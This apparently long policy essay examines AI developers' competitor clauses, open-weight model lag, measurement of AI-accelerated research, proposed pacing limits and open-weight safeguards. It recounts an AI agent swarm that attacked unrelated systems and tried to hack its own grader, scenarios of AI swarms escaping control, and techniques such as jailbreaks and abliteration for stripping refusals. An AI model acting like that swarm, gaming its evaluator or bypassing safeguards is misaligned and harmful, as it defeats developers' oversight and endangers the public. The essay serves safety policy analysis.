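A short lag can therefore stop both clauses from applying, because Anthropic's lead would be too small for the first and a competitor would be too careless for the second. Anthropic would then use its own judgement about whether to pause.

The burden of proof has also shifted. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. The delay clauses apply only with clear or strong evidence about competitors, so the company now tends not to be bound by them when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The threshold for automated research makes this harder, because a company can meet it if AI doubles its pace of progress. An outsider can download and test an open-weight model, but cannot see how much it has sped up the developer's research.

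These clauses may already be relevant. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the automated research threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this announcement on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The first clause covers models the company "will imminently develop", so it could apply before any existing model qualifies. Anthropic said in its filing that it was still evaluating the implications. Amodei presented the training delay he disclosed three weeks later as voluntary, which suggests that the company did not consider itself bound by the clause.

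### Extra duties when marginal risk decides the matter

Anthropic can still go ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that others are just as dangerous, but it has to explain that decision in a Risk Report, a public assessment it issues every three to six months. Anthropic calls this kind of argument marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Risks from an open-weight model fit that description better than risks from a closed one, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

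Anthropic takes on extra duties when it judges that AI systems like its own pose high risk across the industry and justifies continuing partly because it adds little to that risk. In its report, it must then compare its models' abilities and protections with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to say when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

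If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, must both approve it. This makes it harder to use competitors as a casual excuse, but Anthropic decides whether the role was major. The trust also has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

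A comparison with open-weight models can also become outdated before the next report, because the lag between open and closed models is about as long as the time between reports. The August 2026 report covered models as they stood on 15 July. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about six weeks later, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Anthropic did not need a marginal-risk argument for automated research in that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

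### GovAI's objections

A company that lowers a safeguard because of a competitor must correctly judge that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own will not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that companies could easily go wrong on all three judgements, and that none has published a method for making them.

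Companies struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 showed. Competitors may exaggerate a model's performance in their announcements or rely on tests that are not comparable. Their safeguards are even harder to judge, because some are secret and others don't visibly affect the model's answers. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate its own safeguards and underrate everyone else's.

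These objections are weaker when the competitor's model is open-weight, because a company can run the same tests on that model as on its own and see how easily the model's safeguards can be removed. For biological weapons, those tests might still be inconclusive, as Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 suggests.

The third judgement is difficult for any competitor's model. The brief gives three conditions under which lowering a safeguard would leave misuse unchanged:

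- Attackers know that the competitor's dangerous model exists.
- They can switch to it easily.
- Using both models together gives them no extra advantage.

The brief rates the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. It notes that switching from a closed model to an open one may be especially hard. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 attackers blocked each month switch to an open-weight model, so removing the block would help the other 20. Those 20 are probably the least able, but they are the people a biological weapons threshold is meant to stop.

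Models can also be more dangerous in combination. An attacker could use a closed model for the hardest part of a plan and an unguarded open-weight model for the steps the closed one refuses. If the closed developer then relaxes its safeguards, the attacker gets the stronger model's help with every step. This danger is more likely while the closed model is still more capable, so a company has to be sure that the open-weight model has fully caught up before using it to justify weaker safeguards.

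Some harms grow with the number of users, whatever competitors do. If one company's chatbot worsens users' delusions or gives bad medical advice, the total harm increases when a second company copies its weak protections, because more people are exposed. The risk of losing control also increases with each additional model. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and with ten such models it is nearly 10%. An open-weight model does not reduce the danger from a closed model that acts against its developer.

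Small increases in risk can also add up. If each company accepts a model 5% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, then after ten such decisions the riskiest model is 63% riskier than the original baseline, though nobody approved an increase of more than 5%. Comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, would reveal the total increase. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this kind of "risk creep". Safety standards could also fall suddenly if one developer drops its safeguards and the rest follow to stay competitive.

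The brief also warns that an AI company that drops its safeguards because of a competitor could be legally liable for resulting harm. It compares this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, yet some courts would hold all five liable. The AI company might be in a worse position because it had already recognised the danger and guarded against it, so it could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

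### What can be said for the clauses

Despite these objections, the companies' basic argument still holds for some measures. If a safeguard uses a fifth of a model's computing power and stops almost nobody, the company could save more lives by spending the money elsewhere. Strict classifiers also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI's conditions would prevent some of the abuses GovAI fears, because a company that has to announce and publicly defend a reduction is less likely to make one on a whim.

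When an open-weight model catches up with a company's own model, the company should assess each safeguard separately. Measures aimed at skilled attackers, such as expensive defences against weight theft, lose most of their value for the company's model because those attackers can use the open one instead. Refusals and simple filters cost little and remain useful against people who would not switch to the open model. Protections against a model's own misbehaviour should stay as they are. None of the six companies fully separates its safeguards in this way, although Google DeepMind comes closest by applying its exception to weight security.

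### Whether companies have used the clauses

Williams and colleagues found clauses that would let companies lower their safeguards, but they describe no company that had done so in response to either an open-weight or a closed model. Two of them wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards at a time when it might have tried to argue for weaker ones. On 1 September 2026, days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for hacking. The designation means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards. However, the episode is only limited evidence of restraint, because GLM-5.3 trailed the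 best closed models at building attacks and so was a weaker comparison than OpenAI's clause requires.

Anthropic's objection to the June 2026 order against Fable 5 came close to a marginal-risk argument. But Anthropic cited GPT-5.5, a closed model, and was contesting a government restriction rather than proposing to weaken its own safeguards.

The clearest retreat was from Anthropic's plan to secure the weights of more capable models against state-backed thieves. In February 2026, it turned that plan into a recommendation for the whole industry. It justified the change by pointing to how developers in general behave, without singling out open-weight models. It also had a practical reason, since Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says no one can yet achieve the very highest level of security.

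The absence of an announced reduction in safeguards reveals little about Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. They compare a model with others before deciding whether it counts as dangerous, so an open-weight model could let them skip a safeguard without any public sign. If they also published the model's result against a fixed baseline, readers could tell whether it had passed because it was harmless or because other models were equally harmful.

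### The argument over the dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by restating the company's 2023 promise, but a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had not matched them. In GovAI's later review, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this an escape clause and conclude that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle.

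Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Under the rewritten policy, it starts with a lower level and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the new policy then leaves the weaker protection in force, whereas the old one would have kept the stronger.

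Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's change. A company that has publicly promised to pause damages its reputation if it releases a model without proper safeguards, and an actual pause would be a credible warning that could push governments to act. A report that admits unacceptable risk while defending the release would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

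They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they saw three options for a company that could not meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its models. They preferred the third option. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly protections or a pause.

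The new policy shifts that temptation to judgements about competitors. Anthropic now has less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, but it benefits from concluding that its lead is small or that a competitor is careless. Outsiders will find those judgements hard to check, especially when they depend on forecasts of a competitor's next model.

The most lasting complaint is the loss of trust. Many people had understood the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic did not correct them. They suggest it could have offered firmer promises in exchange, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. They also point out that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay, which outlines legislation, partly addresses that criticism. It is still unclear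 whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

Other critics reject the idea that a careful company needs to stay at the front. Anthropic's strategy is to lead by example, so that competitors copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz, who cites this concession, considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and argues that spreading them does not justify racing to build more powerful AI. The concession weakens Anthropic's case against pausing alone, since falling into second place would reduce the company's influence without ending it. The concession would matter less if the pause were long enough for open-weight developers to overtake Anthropic too.

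Defenders of the change doubt that keeping the promise would have achieved much. In the forum discussion *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one participant wrote that nobody would feel safer today if Anthropic had stopped six months earlier. Another thought a lone pause would work better later, once more researchers at other companies were worried. The discussion also contrasts a pause over vague concerns with the decision to hold back Mythos, which was based on specific dangers that people could easily understand.

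Since the rewrite, Anthropic has acted more cautiously than its written obligations require. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. In the same month, Mowshowitz concluded from the stock market filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, yet in November the company disclosed a training delay of at least six weeks. Nolan reported that the shares rose on the news, although the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that investors will punish any pause.

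Competitors and the public can't rely much on voluntary pauses of this kind, because they can't predict when the next one will happen or how long it will last. Amodei makes one statement that doesn't depend on what competitors do. He believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise.

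## Loss of control and automated AI research

Competitor clauses assume that guarding one's own model does less to prevent misuse once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. This reasoning mostly fails for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot reliably stop it. An attacker whom Anthropic blocks can switch to Moonshot's Kimi, but if Anthropic's monitoring stops a model from sabotaging research, the sabotage does not happen at Moonshot instead.

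Harm can also occur before a model is released. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the breach of Hugging Face as the work of a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents. The agents attacked systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Refusing dangerous requests from customers would not have helped, because nobody had requested the attacks.

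Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless leader's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through its own conduct, and that a follower's equally capable model, released later, has a 3% chance. The combined risk is about 4.9%. If the leader cuts its model's risk to 0.5%, the combined risk falls to about 3.5%, whether the lag between the two models is one month or 18.

However, the follower's 3% remains. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months, using a lasting network of hijacked computers. If he is right, and open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months in hacking, anyone with enough hardware could run such a swarm starting sometime between July 2027 and April 2028, and nobody could switch off every copy.

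### Spending a lead on safety research

A leader could use those months to learn how to control such models and teach the followers before they build their own. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

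For this to work, the leader has to know how far ahead it is. Published scores are a poor guide because they leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's charts from December 2026 include three such models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic therefore has a longer lead over the open-weight models than outsiders can measure, but it cannot see what Moonshot or DeepSeek is training. A company that believes it has a six-month lead when it has three months will plan research that it cannot finish in that time.

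A delay also has to be long enough for the research it is meant to allow. Anthropic expects to make useful progress on alignment and weight security in a delay of about six weeks, but other problems have no schedule. For example, many labs watch for misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and nobody knows how long it will take to find a replacement for that method. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Researchers therefore have to make progress faster than their current tools deteriorate.

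Finally, the results have to reach the followers, which is easier for loss of control than for misuse. Criminals want to remove a model's refusals, but hardly anyone wants a model that sabotages its own user, so an open-weight developer has a reason to adopt a published alignment method and most users have a reason to leave it in place. Monitoring is harder to pass on because each user has to run it. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident, and a developer in a hurry may skip a method that costs money or makes the model less useful.

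If followers ignore the research, a leader could still do what Amodei's second essay suggests and use its own well-aligned models to defend against the followers' badly aligned ones. This defense works best while the leader is still ahead, so a company that uses its whole lead for research is less able to rely on it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All this assumes that the value of a month's lead stays about the same, which may not be true if AI is speeding up AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better ones, which then help build their successors even faster. The best public evidence of how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

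METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

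METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and performance on open-ended work may not have improved as much.

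*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Readers cannot check most of the case because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had a real reason to withhold this information, since its lead shrinks if rivals learn its methods, but the redactions also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether that lead exists.

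An earlier episode shows why outside access still helped. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty, and METR used its figures to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its review of the report, METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

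How much of the speed-up comes from AI is a separate dispute. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train finished models, and a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has every reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

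software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs raises it by 100%. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell how much research compute Anthropic added.

If METR is right, individual researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates by how much. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by better algorithms, so if only the algorithms are speeding up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on a very uncertain tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally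 estimate their own increase at about twelvefold.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She adds that a naive extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. Each step relies on a guessed number, and staff impressions are weak evidence, so the result is better read as a warning about how fast the value of a lead could change than as a forecast.

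The same tools could help safety researchers. By Tadepalli's formula, ten times the labour with the same compute produces about 3.5 times the progress, so a four-month lead would allow 14 months of work at the old rate. But METR's finding concerns tasks with clear answers. Determining whether a model is secretly working against its developer is not that kind of task, and a misaligned model would be a poor assistant for it.

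### Whether automated research widens the lag

Suppose a leader is four months ahead when automated AI research doubles its rate of progress, while the follower's rate stays the same. A year later, the follower is as capable as the leader was eight months earlier, so the backward-looking lag has doubled. The follower needs another 16 months to reach the leader's present level, so the forward-looking lag has quadrupled.

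If the follower's pace also doubles once it has a model as good as the one that sped up the leader, it follows the leader's path four months behind. The lag stays at four months, but each month now represents twice as much progress. Automation widens the lag in months only if the leader's speed-up depends on something the follower still lacks when its models catch up.

Differences in computing power are the most obvious reason the gap might widen. By Tadepalli's formula, a follower with the same labour as the leader but a tenth of its research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace. Running automated AI researchers also takes compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their own models as ordinary users do. If Tadepalli is right that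 compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the leaders should be pulling away.

Among public models, the gap between open and closed models is not widening, since the lag is still within its range of the past two years. A steady lag behind an accelerating leader means the followers have accelerated too. The gap may be widening between the labs' internal models and everyone else's, and the November model on Anthropic's chart makes that plausible.

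Followers can share in the speed-up in several ways, such as distilling a released model or paying to use it for programming and research. A leader that keeps its best model internal blocks both, but loses the revenue and outside scrutiny that a release would bring.

A company's methods can leak regardless of what it does with its models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. People had generally guessed higher. If methods explain more of Anthropic's lead than large training runs do, a rival who learned them would need less hardware to match its models.

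Theft of the weights does the most damage, because the thief can use the stolen model to do AI research and keep up afterwards. A thief with few chips could run fewer copies and would benefit less, but weight security still matters more for a model that can do AI research than for one that can only answer questions.

### Amodei's speed limit

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said that all the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." Anthropic has since delayed a major training run, which counts against the strongest version of that suspicion.

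Amodei's September essay set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
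3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Even at the slower pace he wants, Amodei writes, "Progress will still seem fast".

The second essay, from November, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is a compulsory wait between finishing a frontier model and using it to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

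This kind of wait uses up much less of a lead than a training pause does, because the company keeps working with its previous model. Suppose the new model would speed up research by 20%. A company that waited 90 days to use it would lose about 15 days of progress at the new pace, and one that waited 14 days would lose just over two. Four 90-day waits a year would use up two months, or half of a four-month lead. If each new model doubled the pace, a single 90-day wait would lose 45 days. The limit therefore sets a company back most when self-improvement is fastest, which is also when evaluators most need the time.

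Amodei's approach to China combines safety talks with export controls on chips. Mowshowitz reports that he backs three chip bills and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The lead is large enough for a 90-day wait, but it is much less clear that it would cover the extra year or two he hopes to gain for alignment. A US law also would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot directly, so the plan can influence open-weight developers in China only through chip controls and diplomacy. Both are contested in the United States. In a follow-up post, Parekh describes Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as opponents all year over China and open-source AI.

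Others object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. Embedded evaluators partly address this concern. During eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR produced a finding that the company had not published, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

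### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal, from 22 November, sets a limit on the models themselves. The limit would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text after its initial training:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so people also call the loss log-perplexity. At a loss of 0.69, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one half.

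OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

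Developers would agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored close to GPT-4.5's 0.876. If the recent trend continues from there, models would reach a loss of 0.7 around the middle of 2027. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that a limit would soon matter.

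Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it misses everything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, a company can move the number by changing how it trains or tests, and a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures behind the first point.

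| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. It also would not have reflected GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2, because Z.ai used the same base model for both, leaving the pretraining loss unchanged.

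Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Combining these measures would catch more of the danger, but they are harder to turn into a rule. METR had exceptional access to one company, yet its estimates of the speed-up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis.

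Loss is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another splits it into 1,300 with an average loss of 0.7. The totals are 900 and 910, so the two models predict the passage about equally well, even though the second has a much lower loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove most of the distortion.

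Open-weight models are easier to check against the limit than closed ones, because anyone can measure a published base model's loss on a text of their choosing. But outsiders can do this only after release, when it is too late to act if the model has crossed the limit. Both OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's measures depend on developers agreeing to take part. A Chinese open-weight developer that declines can carry on, so the participating companies need a long enough lead to reach their milestone first.

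### Followers during a slowdown

The most detailed critique of loss limits is *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It shows that companies could game the measure. In one absurd example, a model that never outputs the letter Z can be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also think that existing base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

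Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang, the progress that builds up unused. Under a cap on training runs, researchers can keep finding better methods without applying them. Those methods can leak or be stolen, which helps the followers. If a company breaks the agreement, or everyone relaxes it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. They still favour Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because even a temporary slowdown provides time, which helps as long as the later rush does not do more harm than the extra time does good.

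Followers can also close the gap without any leak if they keep working while the leader pauses. Slowing down has the same problem. A company at half speed loses its lead half as quickly as one that has stopped, but it also gains extra time half as quickly, so by the formula for training pauses, both need the same lead to gain a given amount of time without falling behind. The table lists that lead for several values of θ, the share of the followers' progress that depends on the leaders' newest models.

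| Time gained | Lead needed, θ = 0 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | About 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 3 months | 3 months | About 2 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 year | 12 months | About 8 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | About 17 months | 12 months |

Current leads of three to seven months are long enough for the first two rows. The extra year that Amodei wants is possible only if the lead is near the top of that range and all the leading closed developers slow down together, so that θ rises to about 0.5. Two years is not possible unless something also slows the followers.

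METR's result suggests that halving Anthropic's pace would only return it to roughly the speed of 2024 and most of 2025. Followers would probably still gain on it, because the steady lag on public models indicates that they have sped up too. A follower still working at the earlier speed would not gain.

Export controls could preserve the lead that the leading developers would otherwise lose by slowing down. If the controls slowed the followers in the same proportion, the lead would last as long as both slowdowns did. Amodei is right to pair export controls with a slowdown, though smuggled chips and data centres abroad have weakened the controls so far.

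The overhang gives the leading companies some protection against losing their lead. If an open-weight developer catches up, a company that has kept discovering methods can start using them and pull ahead again within months. It would then be making its fastest progress when it was under the most pressure to skip the checks, which is the situation Amodei and Kaplan want to avoid.

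## Release limits for open-weight models

The leading developers' head start would last longer if open-weight developers held back their models' most dangerous abilities. An open-weight developer could set its own capability threshold, test each model before publication and, if the model exceeded the threshold, remove the dangerous skill or keep the weights private. The open-closed lag would then grow for hacking or biological weapons but stay the same for translation, mathematics and ordinary programming.

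Any such limit has to take effect before publication, and the available measures differ greatly in how much of their effect survives it.

### Removing dangerous training data

An attacker who disables a model's refusals still cannot use a skill the model never learned. Moonshot relied on this when it prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro for release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. It then compared the model with a similar version trained with the hacking-related data left in.

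In the test that Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model gets the source code and compiled program for software, such as the Linux kernel, that has a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint. It succeeds if it runs code of its choice on the target within three attempts. Constantin gives Moonshot's scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
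| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only a sixth of the 57 points the model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. Moonshot published the two models' weights a little over three months apart, so at a steady pace of progress the removal set hackers back two to three weeks. Measured in log-odds of success, which adjust for the way scores tend to flatten near the top of a test, it erased about a quarter of the gain, or nearly four weeks. Attackers may not have been delayed even that long, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash did better on the test than the model Moonshot released.

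The removal had a small effect partly because it came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it started with whatever hacking ability Kimi K3 already had. Hacking also overlaps with programming, since a model that can find and repair a memory error has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Moonshot kept the programming ability it wanted, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

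Biological knowledge is easier to separate from other subjects, and developers can filter it out before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

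Such an attack takes little computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly nine hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The text is harder to get, particularly for someone who doesn't know what to look for. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it along with a question, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against the unskilled individuals Amodei worries about most, and least against a group that already has expert documents.

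### Refusals and training meant to resist tampering

Most open-weight developers rely on refusals instead, which have gaps even before anyone tampers with the model. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models.

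SaferAI's results look worse. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the non-profit's hacking or biology tasks. The biology tasks covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to how a request is worded. Kimi K3 was no stricter about hacking. According to TechInformed, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations when British and American government testers asked.

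These tests left the models' refusals in place. Someone who has the weights can use a technique called abliteration to find and suppress the internal activity that produces refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that withstand hostile fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training and adjusted the weights until the attacks stopped working. Their safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) then showed that small changes to an attack could defeat such defences. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that methods applied after the main training had struggled to last more than a few dozen steps. A developer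 cannot yet rely on these methods for a model above a weapons threshold.

Separate filters have a simpler weakness, which is that whoever runs the model can leave them out. The French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A school could run it alongside an open-weight model, but an attacker would run the model without it.

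### Delayed publication and staged access

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3 than open-weight developers usually do. It wrote in the model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. Axios reported that in August Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

Under the Z.ai plan quoted in Interconnects, selected security partners would test the model first, Z.ai would then broaden access through its own service, and it would release the weights last. On that service, Z.ai screens requests with a classifier and monitors the model's chain of thought.

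Z.ai acknowledged in advance that it would lose this control once the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues later got past the model's protections in most of their attempts. The model card gives detailed hacking scores but no safeguard results, so outsiders cannot tell what the two weeks of work changed. Hugging Face has since counted about 410,000 downloads of the model in one month.

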